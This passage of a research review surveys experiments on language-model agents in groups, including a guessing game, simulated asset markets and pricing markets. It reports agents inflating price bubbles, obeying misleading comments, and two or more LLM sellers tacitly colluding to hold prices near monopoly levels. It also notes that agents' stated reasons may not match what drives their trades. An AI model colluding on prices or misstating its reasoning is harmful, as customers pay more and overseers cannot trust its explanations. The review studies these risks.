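Redundant information is available from either agent, so it survives if one fails. Synergistic information can be destroyed by the loss of one agent. It also requires agents to differ, since identical agents acting in step can provide only redundant information. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

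The total and the individual amounts do not determine the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy or synergy. Suppose only server A can overload. The two choices together then carry 0.81 bits about an overload, and each alone carries 0.31. Riedl and Rosas calculate a synergy of 0.31 bits, which is how much one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either choice. Another common definition, which they also use, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. It gives a synergy of 0.50 bits for the same system. A reported amount of synergy therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

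### The guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low. If all ten pick the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so most targets require a mix of numbers.

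Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, all agents received the same instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who loves classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

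One test asks whether the group's error *V* predicts the next error better than the members' separate guesses do:

*S* = information in *V* now about *V* next − the sum over all agents of the information in each agent's guess now about *V* next

A positive *S* indicates synergy, but a negative *S* is inconclusive because the formula subtracts information shared by several agents more than once. A second test takes every pair of agents in the group and measures the synergy in the information their current guesses carry about what both will do next. To make estimates possible from short games, Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low". Chance patterns in short records can look like information, so he compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. One kind of shuffling swaps guesses between agents, which destroys any stable roles, and the other rearranges the rounds,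 which destroys coordination over time.

Both tests found synergy overall, but the evidence is uneven. In the first test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence from that test comes from pooling all the groups and from a typical value slightly above zero. In the second test, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups were significant.

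The apparent coordination could also come from the game's feedback. Every agent is told the result of the summed guesses, so a total that is too high tends to lower the next one even if no agent is coordinating with the others. Riedl therefore simulated agents that mechanically halve the remaining range and removed the behaviour that this strategy would predict. When he did this and sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed synergy between pairs. When he kept the three categories but removed only a straight-line trend over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. Riedl considers the first check the better test of coordination, and it is the more relevant one, but a result that reverses with the correction needs replication on other tasks.

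The clearest difference between the conditions was in a third measure, how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. It was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive in the theory-of-mind condition. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two among them, so the theory-of-mind prompt seems to have aligned agents with the group's goal without creating more complex combinations.

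Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the theory-of-mind prompt. Some regularly guessed high and others low. But the personas made these agents different from the start, and the theory-of-mind prompt itself suggested such roles. The plain condition is the fairer test of whether identical agents develop roles, and Riedl attributes the differences there to random variation and temporary drift. Every group with the theory-of-mind prompt also had personas, so the experiment can't show how the prompt would affect identical agents.

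Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the idea that a team needs both a shared aim and different contributions. Evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between high and low totals. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others would do.

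### Whether these systems are multi-agent at all

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of this research uses the term "multi-agent" for systems that lack the features it originally implied. In the older field of multi-agent systems, agents respond to their surroundings, take the initiative, and negotiate or compete with others that have their own goals. Developers train most language models individually to answer users, then script their cooperation through prompts or a coordinator. Some of the resulting systems are closer to ensembles, which combine the outputs of separate programs. The agents' environment is usually just text. They also tend to take turns or work in fixed parallel steps, although agents in real settings often have to handle messages that arrive while they are busy. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works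 that dealt explicitly with this problem.

La Malfa and colleagues also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it, and most described whatever the researchers found notable. When experimenters pick out interesting episodes after a run, it is hard to tell coordination from coincidence, or from a capable model doing what its prompt implies. La Malfa and colleagues want definitions that a result could contradict. They acknowledge the opposing view that researchers should observe emergence first, as biologists did with flocks of birds and ant colonies.

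Riedl's experiment partly meets the demand for measurement. Riedl defines what would count as synergy and compares it with what uncoordinated agents would produce. The test could come out negative, and in some conditions it did. Mao and Tino's measure also has a clear value for the absence of hierarchy, unlike the one Chen and colleagues used. But the 17-fold error amplification shows that a number alone does not answer the objection.

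The measurements are weaker evidence against the complaint about autonomy. Riedl's agents act simultaneously and never exchange messages, and their roles were clearest when the prompt suggested them. Kim and colleagues' independent teams are ensembles by La Malfa and colleagues' standard, and the other teams in Kim's study follow a structure the experimenters chose. Chen and colleagues' agents did learn together, but they are not language models.

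However, interaction can matter even without social training. The traders in the Santa Fe market had none, and Flint and colleagues' language models still reached collective choices that reversed their individual preferences. La Malfa and colleagues' criticism therefore weakens claims that agents plan or negotiate as a society more than it weakens the finding that populations behave differently from their members.

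Synergy is also too narrow to be the only test of emergence. Once every agent in the naming game uses the same letter, there is no uncertainty about the next round for information about the agents to reduce, so there is no synergy. The settled convention would therefore not count as emergent by Riedl and Rosas's criterion, even though it arose entirely from the agents' interactions.

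## Experimental asset markets with language model traders

The traders in the Santa Fe market and in Brock and Hommes's models followed simple rules. Language model traders have habits learned from human text, and it is hard to know in advance whether those habits will make a market more or less stable. Laboratory markets are well suited to testing this because the experimenter sets the dividend and the interest rate and so knows the fundamental value exactly, whereas in a real market people can argue for years over whether a high price was a bubble.

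### A market made of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, rebuilt a laboratory market from a 2008 paper by Hommes and others, and put language models in place of the human volunteers. Six agents each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. In every period, each agent forecasts the next period's share price, and a higher forecast makes its fund want more shares. The price that balances supply and demand is

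price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest that a safe bank account pays. The agents know both numbers and all past prices, but not the equation, the number of other participants or the others' forecasts. An agent earns up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if it misses by 7 or more.

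The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. High forecasts produce high prices, and because of this positive feedback, agents lose almost no points for a small mistake they all share. Six agents that always forecast 70 would keep the price at 69.5, so their forecasts would be off by less than 0.5 and they would earn 1,294 of the 1,300 points.

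Larger mistakes are harder to sustain because the gap between the price and 60 equals the gap between the forecast and 60 divided by 1.05. If agents always forecast 207, the price would be 200 and they would earn nothing. Agents can keep earning money with a large gap only if it keeps growing. Forecasts are exactly right when the gap grows by 5% per period, which economists call a rational bubble. Saxena and colleagues called a bubble speculative if the gap grew significantly faster. The program rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the price can never exceed 1,003/1.05 = 955. Agents learn about this limit only when they try a forecast above it.

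### Which models formed bubbles

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They tested 15 models, each in markets of six identical agents. In the table, peak prices are averages over all runs, while the last two columns cover only runs with a bubble.

| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
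|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Seven other models | 6–20 each | 0% | 61–95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 6 each | 0% | 60–61 | – | – |

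The seven other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, kept the price below 100, but most of their agents made systematic forecasting errors. Qwen3-14B came closest to people in how often it formed bubbles and how far it overpriced the share, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as human ones and took longer to deflate.

Six calm runs are weak evidence that a model never forms bubbles, because a market that forms them in 39% of runs would produce six calm runs out of six about 5% of the time. The evidence is stronger for Gemini-3-Flash, because its agents forecast exactly 60 throughout every run.

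Saxena and colleagues think bubbles need agents of middling ability. The agents must be able and willing to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but the most capable ones work out that the share is worth 60 and stay at that price. This explanation was fitted after the fact to only 15 models. An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the part about extrapolation. Speculative bubbles formed in nearly all of 20 runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, and in none of 40 with it off. When a few sentences added to the prompt told the non-reasoning version to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. It is therefore risky to describe either the presence or the absence of bubbles as a fixed trait of the model.

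The results may also partly reflect recall of the original experiment from training data. When shown the instructions, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the experiment, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main result. These five include all three models that held the price at about 60. Recall cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 could identify the experiment and still formed a bubble every time, and a capable model can divide 3 by 0.05 to get 60 without having read about the experiment. None of the models could state that human bubbles had come close to 1,000, but Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions.

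Changing a few names might not remove this advantage. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes models that inferred masked company names and dates from small clues. A market with an unfamiliar pricing rule would be a better test.

### Mixed markets

Apart from Qwen3-32B, each model either always formed bubbles or never did. Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six models: two that always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that made biased forecasts without bubbles (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that stayed at or near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini). They ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed, and bubbles formed in 26 runs. In six of those, the first 25 periods were fairly calm, so they would have looked stable in a shorter test.

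The two bubble-forming models could hardly have done this alone. Suppose a share *n* of the agents forecasts that the next gap between the price and 60 will be *k* times the last gap, and the rest forecast 60. The gap then changes by a factor of *nk*/1.05 each period, as in Hommes's market of trend followers and fundamentalists. If two of the six agents extrapolate, *k* has to exceed 3.15 for the gap to grow, but if all six do, it only has to exceed 1.05. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660 even if every other agent had forecast the maximum allowed. The price went well above 660, so they must have changed their forecasts.

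To see how, Saxena and colleagues placed each of these two models in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both began at the fundamental value, lost points and took up trend-following, much as Brock and Hommes's traders switch to whatever has paid best. They did so with different results:

| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
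| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

According to its stated reasons, Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and moved ahead of them. It earned more than the Qwen3-14B agents in its market and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value for longer, which slowed the bubble but reduced its own earnings. In this market, the more profitable adaptation was also the more destabilising. The stated reasons fit the earnings, but Ren and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning can differ from the process behind its trade, so the reasons are weak evidence of what the models computed.

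Other experiments suggest that language models switch trading styles in a less orderly way than the traders in Brock and Hommes's model. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran year-long market simulations with several recent models and found that their switches only partly matched theories of investor behaviour.

Mixing models does not always make the outcome uncertain, since markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other agent formed bubbles in every run. Earlier, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (*LLM Trading*, 2025) ran both markets of identical agents and markets in which several models competed, but could not robustly reproduce the large bubbles that people create in the same design. The model traders knew the fundamental value and varied less in strategy than people do.

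The even split in Saxena and colleagues' mixed market comes from a single combination of models, and with only 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. The split may also depend on group size. In a market of six agents, one agent can raise the price by 10 by raising its forecast by 63, but in a market of 600 it would have to raise its forecast by 6,300, far above the limit. Chance differences between agents would largely cancel out in a market that large, so the same mixture might form bubbles nearly always or nearly never. Similarly, Flint and colleagues found that large populations were more predictable than small ones in the naming game.

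### A floor on collective error

Errors cancel in a large population only if they are independent. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, calculate what happens when they are not. They split each trader's order into a corrective part, which is proportional to the gap between the price and the fundamental value, and a residual, which is everything else. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's residual and ρ the average correlation between the residuals of two traders. The average residual of *N* traders then has the variance

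Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

This result comes from adding the *N* variances of σ² each and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then dividing by *N*². As traders join, the variance of the average falls toward a floor of ρσ², which does not depend on *N*. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of about 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48.

| Traders | Variance of the average residual | Variance if residuals were independent |
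|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

Eight traders achieve nearly all the improvement possible from adding traders. No matter how many join, their average residual varies about as much as the average residual of two independent traders.

These figures come from seven language models, each responding to 64 trading scenarios. Ross and colleagues fitted each model's response to the price gap, removed it, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated residuals. Differences in ability, together with whether the two models shared a provider, accounted for 47% to 58% of the variation in these correlations, depending on the test. Sharing a provider made no significant difference by itself, so a firm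 that buys strong models from several companies may gain less variety than it expects.

The link with ability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift many of the results. Residuals can also reflect sensible reactions as well as mistakes, because the scenarios varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, while the calculation removed only the response to the price gap. Two good models that react sensibly to an analyst's warning will react alike, and the method counts their agreement as correlation.

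A higher correlation also does not always raise the floor, because better models may have smaller residuals. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² falls by half, the floor drops from 0.30 to 0.25 times the original σ². Ross and colleagues acknowledge both effects, but their regression measures only the correlation. The claim in their title therefore depends on what happens when such models trade.

### When every trader reads the same thing

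Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Language model traders saw the price and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value. The other participants were noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and a market maker. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

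When language model traders had accurate information, the average distance between the price and the fundamental value fell steadily as they replaced noise traders. In markets made up entirely of language model traders, this distance was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded more cautiously, placing smaller orders for a given gap between price and value. This fits the argument that a more capable model need not make a better market, although the cause here was caution rather than correlated error.

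In a further experiment, every trader received the same eight comments in each round. In the neutral version, the comments pointed in different directions, and every model did better than noise traders alone. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the fundamental value was 25–30% too high. The price then moved further from the fundamental value as the number of language model traders increased, and when they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times that of noise traders alone. Every order by a language model trader pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

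The comments misinformed the agents and also told them to trade on the lower estimate. The result could therefore reflect obedience as much as shared misjudgement, and less capable models that follow instructions might fail in the same way. Real misinformation is also rarely unanimous. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it using a trading agent's reactions, and 26.7% of the fake items changed the agent's trade. In the experiment with the comments, Ross and colleagues used three seeds per condition and only one language model in each market. They varied the share of language model traders, but their formula predicts the effect of the number of traders, which they left for later work.

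Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied false information in *TwinMarket*, a richer simulation in which 100 GPT-4o agents traded ten stock indexes over five simulated months of 2023. Each agent had a profile based on data from real Chinese investors, read news and company figures, and posted on a forum that showed it posts from agents with similar trading records. Optimistic agents bought, prices rose, and the agents became more optimistic, until prices fell back sharply. This is the same positive feedback as in Saxena and colleagues' market, except that these agents also talked to each other. Because the agents also read the prices, a close match between mood and price does not by itself show which drove the other.

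The rumour experiment gives better evidence of causation. Yang and colleagues replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent them to the best-connected agents. The agents' valuations ended 27.5% below those in the normal market, and prices dropped. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Yang and colleagues call this panic selling, though a ratio of 1 means only that sales equalled purchases.

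They also ran the market with 1,000 agents and saw similar overall price movements, close to those of the real index. Much of this resemblance could come from the real news the agents read, or from index data the model memorized in training. Most of the simulated months fall before GPT-4o's training data ends, and Ren and colleagues cite evidence that models can reproduce exact index levels from that period. A later test also casts doubt on the value of adding agents. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, ran an adapted TwinMarket for six trading days with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. As the population grew from 50 to 500, the simulated index matched the real one more closely at first, then less closely.

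Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) also simulates a stock market with language model traders, and argues that researchers can use such markets for counterfactual experiments, which rerun events with one condition changed. TwinMarket's rumour test is one such experiment. It shows how the simulated agents respond, but it can predict how investors would respond only if the agents behave as investors do, and for the same reasons.

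### Herding

Regulators often describe the danger as herding. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Experiments by two economists in the Federal Reserve system suggest the opposite, at least for herding in its strict sense, where traders ignore their own information and copy others' trades.

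Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. A share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier trades. In one version, the price fully reflects those trades, so following the private signal is always best. In the other, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying the majority is sometimes more profitable. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models from 2024 and early 2025, and averaged the results.

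| | People | Language models | Language models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow their signal, full price reaction | 46% | 61% | – |
| Follow their signal, slow price reaction | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herd, slow price reaction | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models herded less than people because they ignored what they could have inferred from other trades. In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal, reasoned that the share was worth 30 because signals are right 70% of the time, and decided to sell. But the earlier purchases reflected other traders' signals, which made the share worth about 83 even after one bad signal. The models never herded in the 37% of their decisions where herding would have been the profitable choice.

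When Hansen and Lee added guidance on when herding pays, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A bank that tunes its agents for profit would presumably also make them herd more. The colour of the signals mattered too. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, they did so only 51% of the time, and in 25% of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good.

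Prompts also have large effects in other trading experiments, though not always the intended ones. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language model traders forecast that price trends will continue and, like people, sell winners too early and keep losers too long. It also reports that prompts can readily change the traders' reasoning. Cao and colleagues wrote prompts describing increasingly cautious investors and checked whether orders shrank. In five of six tests, at least one description led to larger orders than a less cautious one. The finding that language models herd less than people therefore holds for particular models and instructions, and may not carry over to the agents that firms deploy.

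It also does not remove the other dangers. Hansen and Lee (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, distinguish herding from momentum trading, which follows past prices, and from the correlation that arises when many firms use the same models. Saxena and colleagues' agents never saw one another's trades, but they still produced bubbles by following the price. Ross and colleagues' traders moved together because they read the same comments.

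### Mixture or similarity

Saxena and colleagues and Ross and colleagues measure different things, which may explain why the former seem to find danger in mixing different models and the latter seem to find it in models that behave alike. Saxena and colleagues test whether a price that depends on forecasts drifts away from the fundamental value, and how much the result varies between runs. Ross and colleagues measure how much error remains when many traders respond to the same information about a value that their trading cannot change.

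In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, six copies of Qwen3-14B formed a bubble every time. The mixed market was less dangerous, forming one only about half the time, but its outcome was also less predictable. The calmest market consisted of six Gemini-3-Flash agents, which made identical forecasts. Ross and colleagues likewise found that identical models priced the asset well when their information was accurate. In both studies, similarity was harmful only when the agents' shared judgement was wrong.

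Different models can also become similar while they trade. Saxena and colleagues split the forecasting error in their mixed market into disagreement between agents and an error that all six shared, which made up 41% of the total. Under Ross and colleagues' formula, the shared part would be one-sixth, or 17%, if the six agents' errors were independent and equally large. The observed share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. The comparison is rough because these forecasts also set the price, but it suggests that the models did not keep their initial variety. They all had the same price information, and some followed the price instead of their own valuations.

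Variety among models therefore protects a market only while their errors differ. In Ross and colleagues' account, mixing models removes the errors that come from one model's training but leaves those that come from shared information. In Saxena and colleagues' results, the price is itself shared information, and the traders create it. Neither study separates the effects of shared training from those of shared information, because Ross and colleagues never mixed models within a market and Saxena and colleagues gave every agent the same facts. An experiment could separate them by comparing identical models with mixed models, and shared news with separate news, in groups of 6, 60 and 600 agents.

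## Experiments with agents that set prices and trade goods

A bubble eventually hurts many of the traders who contribute to it, but sellers of ordinary goods can all profit from prices that are too high, at their customers' expense. When pricing programs each arrive at such prices separately, economists call the outcome tacit collusion. Competition policy is poorly suited to dealing with it because it typically targets explicit agreements to fix prices.

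### Why a seller might not cut its price

Suppose that sellers A and B offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. They set prices simultaneously in every period and see each other's price afterwards. In a market of 100 people, let

A's customers = 100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*_A)) / [*e*^(4(2 − *p*_A)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*_B)) + 1]

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the two prices and the 1 represents people who buy from neither seller. The cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all of them.

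| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The competitive price is 1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.92, A can raise its profit to 41.0 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if both then charge 1.47 for one period before returning to 1.92, A earns 63.2 over the two periods instead of 67.4. Let δ be the weight that A gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. The cut pays only if

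41.0 + 22.2δ > 33.7 + 33.7δ

which requires δ to be below about 0.63. A more patient seller that expects this punishment will leave its price alone. The sellers never have to exchange a message, but they do have to see past prices and care about future profits.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs learn to set prices in this market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 different situations. It kept an estimated value for every price in every situation, and after each period it updated the value of the price it had just charged:

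new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ was 0.95. The programs started with random prices and gradually shifted to those with the highest values. They had no information about demand and no instructions to cooperate.

In 1,000 sessions with one representative group of settings, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit available from collusion, measured as the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to find a profitable price cut rather than learned to collude. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program lowered its own price by about 13% in response, regardless of the size of the cut. In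 most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

Two further tests support this explanation. When δ was only 0.35, the programs captured 16% of the extra profit, and programs with no memory of past prices also stayed close to the competitive level. Punishment acts as negative feedback because it restores the high price after a disturbance. A stable market can therefore be harmful, and a regulator who looked only for volatility would miss the harm.

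### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with two GPT-4 agents and ran the market for 300 periods at a time. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a program.

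Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first ended with the advice that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the second prompt. Prices were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were near the monopoly level. When asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, agents with the first prompt said yes 20 times out of 20, so they did not lack the information about pricing that the second prompt gave.

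The effects of prompt wording are hard to predict. By the inequality above, an agent that cares less about the future should be more willing to cut its price. But when Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

To test whether an agent's written plans affect its prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain both changes. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

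The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first prompt, when one agent's price fell by 0.10, the other's next price fell by only about 0.01, and the response was weaker still with the second prompt. At that rate, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period would lose less than half of its gain to the other's response. Agents might react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut than to the changes that occurred in these runs. Still, the figures suggest that the agents kept prices high mainly because they were reluctant to cut them, even when a cut would have been profitable. Calvano and colleagues would not call that collusion, since they reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any high prices that learning algorithms reach without human design.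 Customers pay the same either way, but if only reluctance keeps prices high, they could collapse once one seller uses a model that recognizes that a cut would be profitable.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the agents captured 43% of the extra profit. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it profited less from this than GPT-4 had.

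### More sellers and less time

In older laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, though some recent experiments have found more of it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested up to five sellers that ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and were instructed to value long-run profit. The table compares their results with those for Q-learning.

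| Sellers | Q-learning: share of extra profit captured | DeepSeek-R1: price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | – | 3% |

The two columns use different measures. The competitive price also usually falls as sellers join, so a given price is further above it with three sellers than with two. High prices took longer to develop in larger groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents, so part of the decline may reflect the length of the experiment.

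The main practical objection to the Q-learning result is that learning takes too long. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, it took 850,000 periods on average, or about 590 days if programs change prices every minute and more than 2,300 years if they change them daily. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would tolerate even a fraction of that time experimenting. The objection is much weaker for language models, which need no training in the market itself. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 periods, and models may already have learned about pricing strategy from economics textbooks in their training data.

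Economists also dispute what the Q-learning result means. According to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), some researchers have shown that prices can look collusive because programs explore too little, and others attribute such prices to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. These objections are strongest against studies that report only high prices. They are weaker against Calvano and colleagues' main results, in which forced price cuts were rarely profitable, but they suggest that firms could avoid the problem by choosing a different algorithm.

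### Sellers that differ

Competing firms may use different software, and Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between agents lower prices much more than others. Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them cared mainly about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about the other's past prices. It was 2% or 8% against a Q-learning program, depending on whether that program kept learning. But when one agent ran on a model less than half the size of the other's, the markup was still 21%, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead.

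Lee compared the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets of four sellers. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets with Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than the same models were in single-model markets, and mixed markets with Claude were less collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling.

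*Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment on firms that choose how much of two goods to produce, provides similar evidence. According to Lee's summary, it found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Differences in the language models used explain much of the apparent conflict between Lee's high figures for four sellers and those of Keppo and colleagues. If Lee's four DeepSeek sellers all charged the same price, they would have to charge about 9% above the competitive price to capture 24% of the extra profit. That is close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues report for four DeepSeek-R1 agents. The comparison is rough because the DeepSeek versions differ, but it suggests that there is no general answer to how many language model sellers can sustain high prices.

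In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised the price but did not profit most. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The others priced a few cents below Gemini, which responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. If firms switched to whatever earned most, as Brock and Hommes's traders do, they would move from Gemini to DeepSeek. Markets with only DeepSeek sellers captured far less of the extra profit, so this switching might erode the high prices, but Lee kept each seller's model fixed and did not test it. Outside the laboratory, margins at German petrol stations rose where both local rivals adopted pricing software but not where only one did.

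### Agents on both sides of the market

All these pricing experiments use a formula in place of customers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in the Microsoft-led project *Magentic Marketplace*. Some language model agents shop on behalf of customers, and others represent restaurants or contractors. A shopping agent searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays.

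Each customer wants certain items from a business with one or two particular features, such as a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the average price of a meal is $11, a customer who pays $10 for it ends up $12 better off at a suitable restaurant, but $10 worse off at one without live music. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses for all customers in each of two markets, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

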